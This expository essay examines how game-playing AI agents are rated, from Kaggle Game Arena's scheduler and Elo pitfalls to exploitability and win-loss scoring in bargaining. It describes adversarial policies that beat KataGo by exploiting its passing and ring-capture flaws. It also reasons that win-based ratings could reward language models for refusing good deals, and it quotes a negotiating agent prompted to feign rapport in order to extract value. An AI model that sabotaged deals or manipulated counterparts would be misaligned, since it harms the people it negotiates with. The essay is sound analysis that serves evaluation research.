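A tournament organizer who wants only to measure agents chooses matches for a different reason. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheduler for Kaggle Game Arena, where language models compete in ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. The models' weights are fixed, so a match is useful only if it helps rank them.

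For each game, the scheduler fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results so far. It then estimates its confidence in the order of each pair that has played. If $d$ is the fitted difference in skill and $V$ is the approximate variance of that difference, the confidence is

$$q = \Phi\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt{V}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the standard bell curve, as before. A pair that hasn't played has a confidence of 0.5. Up to 0.95, a pair keeps its full target number of matches, $T$. Above that, the target falls to

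$$T\left(1 - \big(20(q - 0.95)\big)^3\right)$$

rounded down. A target of 100 matches becomes 78 at a confidence of 0.98 and 48 at 0.99. If later results lower the confidence, the target rises again.

Scheduling matches to determine the order of agents is different from looking for even matches. Once the order of two agents is clear enough, the scheduler gains nothing from more matches between them, but an agent in training can keep learning from an opponent that it beats half the time, even when both ratings are known precisely. In practice, however, close pairs need the most matches to put in order. Models within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their maximum number of matches, while those at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

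Plomecka and colleagues report that the scheduler played 147,015 matches among 39 models, 61.7% fewer than the 384,200 in a uniform schedule. But in the two team games, it mistakenly counted every match as four separate results. It therefore underestimated the uncertainty in its ratings and stopped too early, so the reduction in those games is overstated. The other eight games needed 61.9% fewer matches. Even with no reduction in the team games, the total reduction would still be 53.3%.

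The percentage also depends on the maximum number of matches, which Plomecka and colleagues chose for practical reasons rather than by statistical calculation. Comparing the reduced schedule's ranking with the full schedule's is a better test. Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 matches. The scheduler used 1,462 of those matches and recovered the same top five every time. A uniform schedule of the same size recovered them in 54.5% of runs.

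That test covered only chess, and the scheduler could still miss a cycle in another game. It calculates its confidence in the order of two models from a fit to all the results, so that confidence can be high even when the two have hardly played each other. If C usually beats A but does worse than A against the other models, the scheduler may assign high confidence to A being better and stop scheduling matches between them. In simulations, the order was correct for 99.87% of pairs with a confidence above 0.95, but each simulated model had a single true skill, which rules out cycles.

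## Whether a higher rating means a stronger agent

Developers keep the highest-rated agent because they take it to be the strongest. In a zero-sum game, a strong agent should beat opponents in general, including ones that never joined the pool. There is a simple argument that a rating can't show this:

1. A relative rating depends only on results within the pool.
2. Selection keeps whatever raises that rating.
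3. General skill raises the rating, but so does countering the pool's most common members.
4. A rising rating therefore does not establish that an agent has become stronger against outsiders.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true by definition, but it matters less when the developer knows from other evidence how strong some members of the pool are. For example, one of OpenAI Five's reference agents had beaten the Dota 2 world champions, so a checkpoint that beat that agent was probably stronger than the champions too.

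Selection keeps whatever raises the rating, but it can only choose among the agents that training produces. If training produced only agents with more general skill, keeping the highest-rated one would do no harm. But training often favors the same traits as selection, because an agent in self-play is rewarded for beating members of the pool. AlphaZero, for example, learned only from games against itself, even though it didn't select a best player or test new versions before using them.

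In some games, an agent can raise its rating by countering the most common members of the pool. This can't happen if every result fits Elo's formula, because an agent with a higher rating then does better against everyone. Most real games depart from the formula. Suppose 60% of a pool plays in one style. One new agent wins 55% of its games against everybody, while another wins 70% against the common style and 35% against the rest. The second agent averages 56%, so it gets the higher Elo rating if every pair plays equally often. Against outsiders who never use the common style, it would win only 35%. The number of agents sharing a style doesn't affect Nash averaging, but an agent can still raise its score by countering the agents that have weight in the equilibrium.

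So the argument holds in any game where some strategies beat only a few specific opponents. It shows that a rising rating doesn't prove strength, but not how often ratings are misleading. Finding that out requires a measure of strength that doesn't depend on the pool of agents being rated.

### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much the best possible opponent can gain against an agent, beyond the value of the game. If $u(y, x)$ is opponent $y$'s average payoff against agent $x$, and $v$ is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly, then

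$$e(x) = \max_y u(y, x) - v$$

In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is zero. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, an opponent averages $r - s$ by always playing paper, $p - r$ by always playing scissors, and $s - p$ by always playing rock. The player's exploitability is the largest of these averages. A player who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible. For the even mixture, all three averages are zero, so its exploitability is zero.

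The more exploitable of two agents can have the higher rating. In a pool with one agent that always plays rock, one that picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, and nine that always play scissors, the rock agent has the highest Elo rating because it beats all the scissors agents. It is the right choice if future opponents also play scissors, but opponents that can study it first can play paper and win every game.

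A Nash mixture of the pool can be exploitable too, because its guarantee covers only opponents in the pool. If the pool contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, and a scissors player from outside the pool beats it every round.

Mixing agents protects against weaknesses that they don't share. If an outsider wins 99% of its games against one of three agents but only 10% against each of the others, it wins about 40% against an even mixture of the three. But if it beats each agent 70% of the time, it also beats every mixture of them 70% of the time. Agents that descend from one ancestor, or that learned by the same method, may well share weaknesses.

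Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly in some small games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that they can only find a lower bound in Go, which has about $10^{172}$ positions. Any opponent that beats an agent gives such a bound. If a win scores +1 and a loss scores −1, and the players take each side equally often, an opponent that wins 90% of its games against the agent shows that the agent's exploitability is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

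### The numbers game

Researchers in evolutionary computation met the same problem in coevolution, where two populations of programs improve by competing with each other. They call a score against rivals "subjective fitness", which corresponds to a relative rating, and a score on an outside measure "objective fitness", which corresponds to absolute performance. The two are hard to compare on realistic tasks. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) notes that objective fitness is difficult, perhaps impossible, to calculate in areas such as robotics.

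Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, invented games simple enough that anyone can see how good a player is. In the simplest version, each player is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Noble's lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describe a run with two populations of 25 players, in which each player was scored against 15 members of the other population. Both populations reached the maximum.

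Relative scores would not have revealed that success, because the two populations' average scores always add up to 100%.

When each player faced one opponent instead of 15, the populations sometimes "disengaged". This can happen when one side is so far ahead that it wins every game, so selection no longer favors higher numbers.

In another version, each player has ten numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher value in the position where the two differ most. A player with one 10 and nine 3s beats a player with ten 6s, because the 10 is 4 points above a 6, while each 3 is only 3 points below. The populations specialized in a few numbers at a time, and no all-round players evolved.

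The most troubling version instead uses the number where the two players differ least. The table shows an invented example with two numbers per player.

| Change | A | B | Deciding number | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50 | 48, 51 | Second | B |
| A lowers its second number | 50, 45 | 48, 51 | First | A |
| B lowers its first number | 50, 45 | 40, 51 | Second | B |
| A lowers its second number | 50, 30 | 40, 51 | First | A |
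| B lowers its first number | 50, 30 | 20, 51 | Second | B |

Each change turns a loss into a win, but A's total falls from 100 to 80 and B's from 99 to 71. Each time, the player lowers the number on which it is narrowly behind, so the other number decides the game. A could also have won its first game by raising its second number to 52, but a score that counts only wins would be the same after either change.

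Noble reports that objective fitness fell in the experiment and that random drift did not cause the fall. A relative score can therefore stay level, or even rise for a while, as quality declines. However, the experiment doesn't show that such declines are common, because the rule that caused this one is artificial and few real games reward a player so directly for getting worse.

The connection between subjective and objective scores can also be measured in less artificial problems, if they are small. Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, used a version of the Majority Function problem small enough to run every solution on every possible test. This let them compare four evaluation methods by how closely each method's subjective scores correlated with the objective score.

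### Matches against ancestors

Larger games rarely allow such a complete test, but a developer can still test an agent against old opponents. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller did this in the 1990s with simulated pursuers and evaders. If both sides improve, a pursuer may catch no more of its current rivals than before, but it should catch more of their ancestors.

*Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) describes how a CIAO plot is made. At the end of a run, the best individual of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one. Each cell of a grid shows one result, shaded by the size of the victory. Steady progress should appear as a smooth change in shade, because older opponents lose by more. Regular cycling should appear as diagonal bands, because an individual beats its recent opponents but loses to slightly older ones.

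Real grids are often harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published examples, of which eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular, tartan-like pattern, but none had regular bands.

To find out what causes the tartan pattern, they evolved players for rock-paper-scissors, where they knew cycles would occur. Two populations of 20 players competed for 256 generations, and each player's genes set how often it chose each move. With the simplest genes, the populations went around the cycle about once every 40 generations, and the grid showed bands. They found that irregular cycling produces a tartan pattern instead, but random drift can produce one too. A developer therefore can't tell from a tartan grid whether training is cycling or drifting at random.

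Testing only the best individual of each generation can also hide problems in the rest of the population. Bader-Natal and Pollack argue in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* that this practice can't detect the common failures that Watson and Pollack identified. They recommend testing the whole population instead. By their formulas, a run the size of Cartlidge and Bullock's would take about 76,000 matches to test the best individuals and 26 million to test the whole population. Using only every tenth generation would reduce the larger figure to about 262,000.

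An Elo curve for the checkpoints of one training run summarizes their results against each other with one number per checkpoint. The curve is good evidence that later checkpoints beat earlier ones, but weaker evidence of how they would do against other agents, because all the opponents come from the same run.

### Building models to top an Elo table

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* simulates developers repeatedly submitting whichever model will get the highest rating. Each model has a level in each of several independent skills. Each prompt gives the skills weights that add up to one. A model's payoff against a rival is the weighted sum of the differences between their skill levels, so one model's gain is the other's loss.

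The simulation starts with random prompts and models. At each step, it accumulates random improvements until a candidate model would rank first, then adds that candidate to the pool. The experiment measured how evenly the models' average skill was spread, using entropy, which Nash averaging also uses to choose an equilibrium. Over 32 trials, entropy fell steadily when the models were ranked by Elo, as they specialized in skills that the starting prompts happened to favour. When they were ranked by the equilibrium ratings described earlier, the models kept a broad range of skills.

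Elo rewards a model's average result. Suppose the prompts give an average weight of 40% to coding and 30% each to mathematics and writing. One more unit of coding skill then raises a model's average payoff by 0.4, while a unit of either other skill raises it by 0.3. The fastest way to raise the model's rating is to keep improving its coding, even though mathematics and writing together carry 60% of the weight.

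Another version of the simulation also added a prompt at each step. It drew 64 random prompts and, under Elo, kept the one that best separated the existing models. If models already differ most in coding, coding prompts separate them best, so the prompts also narrow towards coding and push the next models further in that direction. Under equilibrium ratings, the prompts stayed varied.

The bias here came from common prompts rather than common opponents, but the mechanism is the same as in the argument above. It doesn't require a cycle, because each prompt puts the models in a strict order. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, since a bigger lead in coding always earns a bigger payoff. In a system that counts only wins, a model that already wins nearly every coding prompt would gain more by improving at something else. Falling entropy means that skills became lopsided, not that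 the models got worse overall.

### Beating KataGo without being good at Go

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Judging by its record, it seemed to have few weaknesses. An earlier program, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the top 30. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU-days of training, and its later networks had more than 15,000 GPU-days.

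Wang and colleagues trained adversaries solely to beat KataGo. An adversary could play only legal moves. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but could not see the network's weights. It started from random play and learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against an older, weaker checkpoint. Whenever the adversary won often enough, training moved on to a stronger checkpoint, and later to versions that searched more.

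The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. At that setting, KataGo is about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary claimed one corner of the board and left stray stones in the rest, which KataGo treated as its own territory. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, territory containing enemy stones earns no points, so the adversary won.

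Wang and colleagues fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the outcome. Against the original, the repaired program won 456 of 1,000 games when both played without search, and 461 when both played with it. Wang and colleagues call the two versions about equally strong, but by Elo's formula the repaired one is roughly 30 points weaker. A gate like AlphaGo Zero's would have rejected it, because the original never uses the trick that the repair prevents, so games between the two don't measure the repair's benefit.

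They then trained a new adversary against the repaired version. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captures the whole ring. This adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. With 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues consider much stronger than the best humans, KataGo still lost 95.7% of 1,052 games. The original version, with 10 million steps per move, lost 72% of its games.

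If the players took each colour equally often, these results mean that KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.91 at the weaker setting and 0.44 at the stronger one, out of a maximum of 1. More search made KataGo both stronger and harder to exploit, but with about 2,400 times as much search it still lost most of its games.

The adversaries lose to human amateurs, so the results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. An Elo rating based only on games at the 4,096-step setting would put the adversary about 540 points above KataGo, a program stronger than any human. In a pool of only KataGo copies and the adversary, a rule that kept the highest-rated agent would keep the adversary.

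Czarnecki and colleagues found few cycles among the strongest agents in their pools. But unlike KataGo's adversary, their agents were not designed to beat one particular opponent. A pool can look transitive near the top just because nobody has added an agent designed to beat one of the others.

Adding other strong programs to the pool might not have exposed the weakness. The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to beat several of them consistently. A Nash mixture of programs that all have this weakness would have it too.

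Wang and colleagues report that the core weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack. The rule about passing stopped the trick it was written for, but the next adversary won in a different way.

The attack shows that an agent can be far stronger than every human in ordinary play and still lose almost every game to a weak player that has learned its flaw. KataGo's record against ordinary players is still valid. The flaw came from KataGo's training and would have been there however anyone rated the checkpoints, but a tournament among checkpoints couldn't have revealed it unless one of them happened to use the attack.

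Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, so they infer from its weaknesses that many other systems have similar ones. Timbers and colleagues' results support this within Go. Their attacker beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy played without search and in 65% when it used 800 steps of search. Both programs play Go and were trained in much the same way, so the evidence about other games is indirect.

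### What outside tests can measure

Ratings from self-play have often tracked strength against people, as they did for DeepMind's Go programs and OpenAI Five. In games with a clear order of strength, most ways of beating a pool of strong agents also work against humans. A developer who only wants a program that beats people in ordinary games therefore has good reason to take a large rise in rating as a sign of a stronger agent.

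Testing against humans is slow and requires experts, so the samples are small. A record of 20 wins in 20 games is compatible with a true win rate as low as 86%. Ordinary matches also don't give people much time to find a flaw. The professional testers who beat the Capture the Flag agents needed six hours of practice on one map, and the human experts who beat Go programs had learned from the adversary's games.

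A larger and more varied pool leaves out fewer styles of play. If one in 1,000 independently trained agents would discover a particular attack, a pool of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no agent that discovered it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 agents, and playing every pair in the larger pool would take about 900 times as many games. Checkpoints from one training run are not independent, so thousands of them may provide no more variety than agents from a few separate runs.

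Developers can limit the number of games by testing each checkpoint against fixed reference opponents. Playing 100 games against each of 20 references takes 2,000 games per checkpoint, however many checkpoints there are. These tests can reveal a general decline that ratings within a changing pool would hide, but not a weakness that none of the references exploits. A developer could add KataGo's adversary to the references, but an agent might learn to beat that one opponent and still lose to a variation of its attack.

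Trained attackers search for weaknesses directly, as AlphaStar's exploiters did during training. The computation needed to train them varies widely. The adversary that used the passing trick took 20 processor-days, while the one that captured rings used up to 14% of KataGo's training computation, or about 2,100 processor-days. Few developers have enough computing power to do that for every checkpoint, but they could test the champion before releasing it.

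A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better attacker might have succeeded. When KataGo was limited to eight steps of search, the passing adversary won 15% of games by predicting KataGo's replies from the network alone, which gives no evidence that KataGo was exploitable. The adversary won 88% when it simulated KataGo's search in full, using about eight times as much computation.

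## When both sides could gain

KataGo's flaw made it lose, and the only aim in Go is to win. In a game that is not zero-sum, each player aims to collect as much as possible, and an opponent's gains need not reduce its own. A rating computed from wins and losses can therefore reflect every match accurately and still rank an agent that collects less above one that collects more.

### What a comparison leaves out

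Suppose two players finish a match with payoffs $u_1$ and $u_2$. The sum $u_1 + u_2$ and the difference $u_1 - u_2$ together determine both payoffs. Comparing the payoffs keeps only the difference, and a win-loss record keeps only its sign.

In a zero-sum game, the comparison loses nothing, because the sum is always zero. If one player gets $u$, the other gets $-u$, and the difference is $2u$, so anything that raises the difference also raises the first player's payoff. (Keeping only the sign does lose information, even in a zero-sum game. A poker player who wins one chip in each of nine matches and loses 100 in the tenth has a 90% win rate and is 91 chips down.)

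In other games, a player can increase the difference in scores by gaining a point or by making the opponent lose one, and a win-loss record counts both equally.

*Deviation Ratings* lists Elo as defined only for symmetric two-player zero-sum games. Developers can still compute it for any game, because a record of who won is always zero-sum. In such a record, one side's win is the other's loss, even if both did well in the game.

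### Three cooperators and a defector

The first section described the Prisoner's Dilemma in years of prison. In the usual version with points, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose the four agents in a pool play ten rounds against each other. Three play tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The fourth always defects.

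Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate throughout and get 30 points each. When tit-for-tat meets the defector, the defector gets 5 points in the first round and tit-for-tat gets none. Both then defect for nine rounds and get one point each per round, so the defector wins 14–9.

| | Points in its three matches | Total | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each tit-for-tat** | 30, 30, 9 | 69 | Two draws, one loss |
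| **Defector** | 14, 14, 14 | 42 | Three wins |

The defector has won every match, so any rating based on wins and losses ranks it first, even though it has by far the fewest points. More matches would only make that ranking more certain.

Suppose a developer repeatedly replaces one of the lowest-rated agents with a copy of the highest-rated one. Two defectors get 10 points each when they meet.

| Pool | Each tit-for-tat's total | Each defector's total | Average total |
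|---|---|---|---|
| Three tit-for-tats, one defector | 69 | 42 | 62 |
| Two of each | 48 | 38 | 43 |
| One tit-for-tat, three defectors | 27 | 34 | 32 |
| Four defectors | – | 30 | 30 |

The rule promotes the defector each time, and the average total falls by about half. Even the defectors end up with fewer points than the first defector had. Four tit-for-tat agents would have scored 90 points each.

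Political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments around 1980 in which programs submitted by other people played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit-for-tat won both on total points, though Axelrod pointed out that it never outscored its opponent in any match.

Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in a match. The two players' points differ only in rounds where exactly one of them defects, when the defector gets 5 more. The final margin is five times the difference between their numbers of defections. Tit-for-tat defects once for each time the opponent defected in an earlier round, so the two defect equally often unless the opponent defects in the last round. Tit-for-tat therefore either draws or loses by 5 points, as in the 14–9 result above.

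Tit-for-tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments, could never have scored above 50% on a win-loss record. It does well because it gets good results for both itself and its opponent, which a win-loss record doesn't measure.

### When it pays to do harm

The defector gains by defecting against a cooperator, but selection can also favour an agent that harms others at its own expense, which biologists call spite. The economist Mark Schaffer showed this in the late 1980s for finite populations in which agents with higher payoffs displace those with lower ones. An agent that lowers its own payoff can still displace its rivals if it lowers their payoffs by more.

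Schaffer applied the result to competing firms. In an invented example, two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If each sells 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If one firm raises its output to 6, the price falls to 2, so that firm earns 12 and the other earns 8. The first firm has lost 4 and its rival has lost 8, so the first is now more profitable than its rival.

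If the less profitable firm then copies the more profitable one, both sell 6 units and the price falls to zero, so neither earns anything. A firm that went back to 4 units would earn 8, but its rival would earn 12. Selection by relative profit would therefore undo the change, even though both firms gain from it.

The size of the pool matters when an agent can harm only one rival at a time. Suppose a pool has $N$ agents, and one of them has payoff $x$ while the other $N-1$ average $m$. It pays $c$ to cost one rival $d$. The rivals' average falls by $d/(N-1)$, so the agent's lead over them becomes

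$$(x - c) - \left(m - \frac{d}{N-1}\right) = (x - m) - c + \frac{d}{N-1}$$

The lead grows only if

$$d > c(N-1)$$

With two agents, the harm to the rival only has to exceed the agent's own loss. With four agents, it has to be more than three times that loss, and with 100 agents, more than 99 times. In a large pool, an agent that harms one rival mostly helps the other rivals.

This protection applies to an agent's lead over the average. If a rule keeps only the top agent, an agent just behind the leader can still overtake it by harming only the leader. This works whenever $d - c$ exceeds the gap between them, however large the pool.

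### Head to head, the pool's size stops mattering

A large pool doesn't discourage agents from harming their opponents under a head-to-head rating, because each match compares only the two agents in it. If an agent gives up $c$ of its own payoff to reduce its opponent's by $d$, its margin changes by $d - c$. The margin again improves whenever $d > c$, whether the pool has two agents or 100. No other agent benefits in that match, and the agent can do the same to its next opponent.

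The rating moves only if the harm changes the result, though. Turning a 20-point defeat into a 10-point defeat does nothing for it.

Suppose one of the three tit-for-tat agents makes an extra move at the end of each match that lowers its own score by 1 point and its opponent's by 2. It now beats the other two tit-for-tat agents 29–28 instead of drawing 30–30. It also gives up a point against the defector but still loses, 12–8.

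| | Total before | Total after | Wins before, draws as half | Wins after, draws as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent with the extra move** | 69 | 66 | 1 | 2 |
| **Each other tit-for-tat** | 69 | 67 | 1 | ½ |
| **Defector** | 42 | 40 | 3 | 3 |

Ranked by points, the agent falls from joint first to third, and its lead over its rivals' average shrinks from 9 to 8, as the condition implies for a pool of four. Ranked by wins, it moves from a three-way tie for second to sole second place. A developer who selected on wins would now prefer it to the other tit-for-tat agents, although it has made every agent worse off, including itself.

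Nash averaging doesn't correct this, because the win-loss table it uses leaves out the points each agent earned. The defector beats every other agent, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on the defector. If the payoff is the win rate minus ½, the defector scores 0 and each tit-for-tat agent scores −½. Nash averaging handles duplicates well, and the three tit-for-tat agents are clones, but removing two of them wouldn't change the result.

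### Bargaining at Kaggle Game Arena

Kaggle Game Arena uses a win-loss record for bargaining, one of its ten games, even though both sides can gain. Plomecka and colleagues mark the game as not zero-sum. Two language models divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs, and each has its own private values for the items. They take turns proposing a division, and either can accept the other's latest offer. If they agree before the turn limit, each scores the value of what it receives. Otherwise, both score zero.

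The appendix converts these scores into a single win, draw or loss for each finished episode, counted as 1, ½ or 0 as in Elo. But neither the appendix nor the main text specifies how two item values become one of these results.

Even if the missing rule were supplied, the two models' results would still add up to 1. A deal that is excellent for both could therefore count as a draw at best, and it couldn't raise both ratings.

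The most natural rule is that the model that gets the higher value wins, and equal values are a draw. For example, the pool might contain one book, two hats and three basketballs. The first model values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at 0. The second values the book at 1, the hats at 0 and each ball at 3. The whole pool is worth 10 to each model.

| Outcome | First model | Second model | Second model's record |
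|---|---|---|---|
| First takes the book and hats, second takes the balls | 10 | 9 | Loss |
| First takes the hats, second takes the book and balls | 6 | 10 | Win |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | Draw |

The first outcome gives the two models their highest combined payoff, and the second model gets nine tenths of its maximum. Yet the second model would get a better rating by refusing the deal and getting nothing. Refusing lowers its own payoff by 9 and its opponent's by 10, so $d$ exceeds $c$.

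Such a refusal would take some guesswork, because each model's values for the items are hidden from the other. But a model could follow a cruder rule, such as rejecting any offer the other side seems pleased with.

Deals like the first one are probably common when the two sides value things differently. Softmax's *Negotiation Games* uses a similar contest, in which each side's private values for the pool add up to 10 points, and notes that some other split almost always beats 50/50.

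Game Arena's published results are compatible with the natural rule but don't establish it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol played 22 bargaining episodes, of which Sol won eight, Opus won two and 12 were draws. The draws could be failed negotiations or deals worth the same to both models, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to know which model bargains well.

Converting payoffs to wins gives players a reason to harm each other only in games where they can. It is harmless in the Coin Game, another of the arena's games, in which two teams collect coins on separate boards and the team with the better score wins. Plomecka and colleagues treat only the comparison of scores as zero-sum. A team can't reach the other's board, so it can win more often only by collecting more.

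Converting scores into wins and losses is also useful because Game Arena combines ten games into one leaderboard. There is no sensible way to average poker chips with boxes and hats, but wins and losses mean roughly the same thing in every game.

These points concern what the scoring would reward if someone used it to select models. Plomecka and colleagues describe a system for evaluating finished models, and they report no case of a developer keeping, copying or training a model because of its bargaining rating. A high rating is therefore not evidence that a model learned to sabotage deals.

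Gemini 4 Carbon leads the bargaining table, 317 Elo points above GPT-5.4 mini in last place, but its rating isn't clear evidence of skill at making deals. The model may have got more for itself than other models did, or it may have left its opponents with less. The average value each model obtained and how often it reached a deal would help distinguish these explanations.

### What negotiators earn when points count

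A competition organized by Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure can matter. According to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release on their paper, people from more than 40 countries designed agents that negotiated with each other over 180,000 times in a round-robin. The organizers measured outcomes including whether the agents reached a deal, how much value each claimed and how much they created together.

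One entrant told its agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. If each failed negotiation had counted as a draw, the agent would have received half a win for it. Whether the agent would have ranked well depends on the results of its completed deals, which the press release doesn't include.

Agents designed to be warm did consistently better than cold ones, though not all the warm agents were generous. One successful agent had instructions to build rapport like a therapist and then use what it learned to extract "every drop of value".

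*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* measured both the sum and the difference in more than 5,000 negotiation games among over 30 language models. The games covered the division of items, treaties and public budgets. Models with a higher Elo on LMArena (a later name for Chatbot Arena) made deals that were more efficient for the two sides together, but they also took a larger surplus from weaker models. Choosing a higher-rated model therefore didn't guarantee that both sides would be at least as well off. A win-loss record would have shown the larger surplus but not the gain in efficiency.

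### Rating the payoffs themselves

The simplest remedy is to rate each agent on the points it gets. In the pool of three tit-for-tats and a defector, the defector would then come last, and copying the top agent would lead to a pool where every agent cooperates. The agent with the extra move would rank below the plain tit-for-tats because it gives up some of its own points.

The investment firm Paradigm runs a contest in which people write instructions for an agent that divides books, hats and balls with a fixed baseline agent. It ranks entries by their mean score over ten games, and the leading entry averages 93.4%. Its author made 61 attempts, so some of that score may come from luck or from instructions tailored to this one opponent.

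Selecting on points doesn't always reward cooperation. If the pool consists of one tit-for-tat agent and three defectors, tit-for-tat scores 27 points and each defector scores 34, so a rule based on points removes tit-for-tat. It needs at least one partner to cooperate with. And if a defector joins three agents that always cooperate, it gets 150 points while they get 60 each. Rating on points removes the reward for harm that lowers the agent's own score, but still rewards harm that raises it.

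A developer who also cares about the other side could score each match by combining the two payoffs. Adding them rewards an agent for letting itself be exploited. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 against a defector, but the defector gets 50, so the match scores 50, while tit-for-tat's 14–9 defeat scores only 23. Multiplying the payoffs avoids this, since the cooperator's match against the defector scores 0, tit-for-tat's defeat scores 126 and a match between two cooperators scores 900.

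Another approach keeps the points and looks for equilibria. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, does this with language models that divide items. But there may be several equilibria. If everyone else picks tit-for-tat, picking it too earns 30 points a match, while picking the defector earns 14. If everyone else picks the defector, picking it too earns 10, while picking tit-for-tat earns 9. Both are equilibria, and each makes a different agent look best.

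Deviation ratings (described in the section on Nash averaging) settle that choice by a fixed rule, but in this example they produce a tie. In the equilibrium they select, both players use tit-for-tat one time in 17 and both defect the rest of the time. A player who commits to either agent in advance loses 16/17 of a point on average, so both agents get a rating of −0.94. *Deviation Ratings* argues that strict equilibria tend to have higher payoffs, but in this one each player averages about 11 points a match, compared with 30 for steady cooperation.

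Deviation ratings remove the reward for giving up points to harm an opponent. They stay the same if a player's payoff changes by an amount that depends only on the other players' choices. An agent that gives up 1 point to take 2 from an opponent, whatever the opponent does, therefore gains nothing from the opponent's loss, and its own lost point can only hurt its rating. For the same reason, an agent gets no credit for giving an opponent 2 points.

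Developers can also set an absolute threshold and reject any agent below it. In the original pool, tit-for-tat averages 2.3 points a round and the defector 1.4, so a minimum of 2 would exclude the defector. In a pool of four defectors, each averages 1 point and fails. Under a relative rating, the four would tie, and the developer could still select one of them.

An average over the pool still depends on who is in it, so a threshold works better with fixed partners, though the choice of partners then matters. Against one partner that always cooperates, one that plays tit-for-tat and one that always defects, an agent that always defects earns 50 + 14 + 10 = 74 points, while a tit-for-tat agent earns 30 + 30 + 9 = 69. Any threshold on the total that excludes the defector also excludes the tit-for-tat agent. A separate minimum of 25 points against the tit-for-tat partner would exclude only the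 defector, which earns 14 there, while the tit-for-tat agent earns 30.
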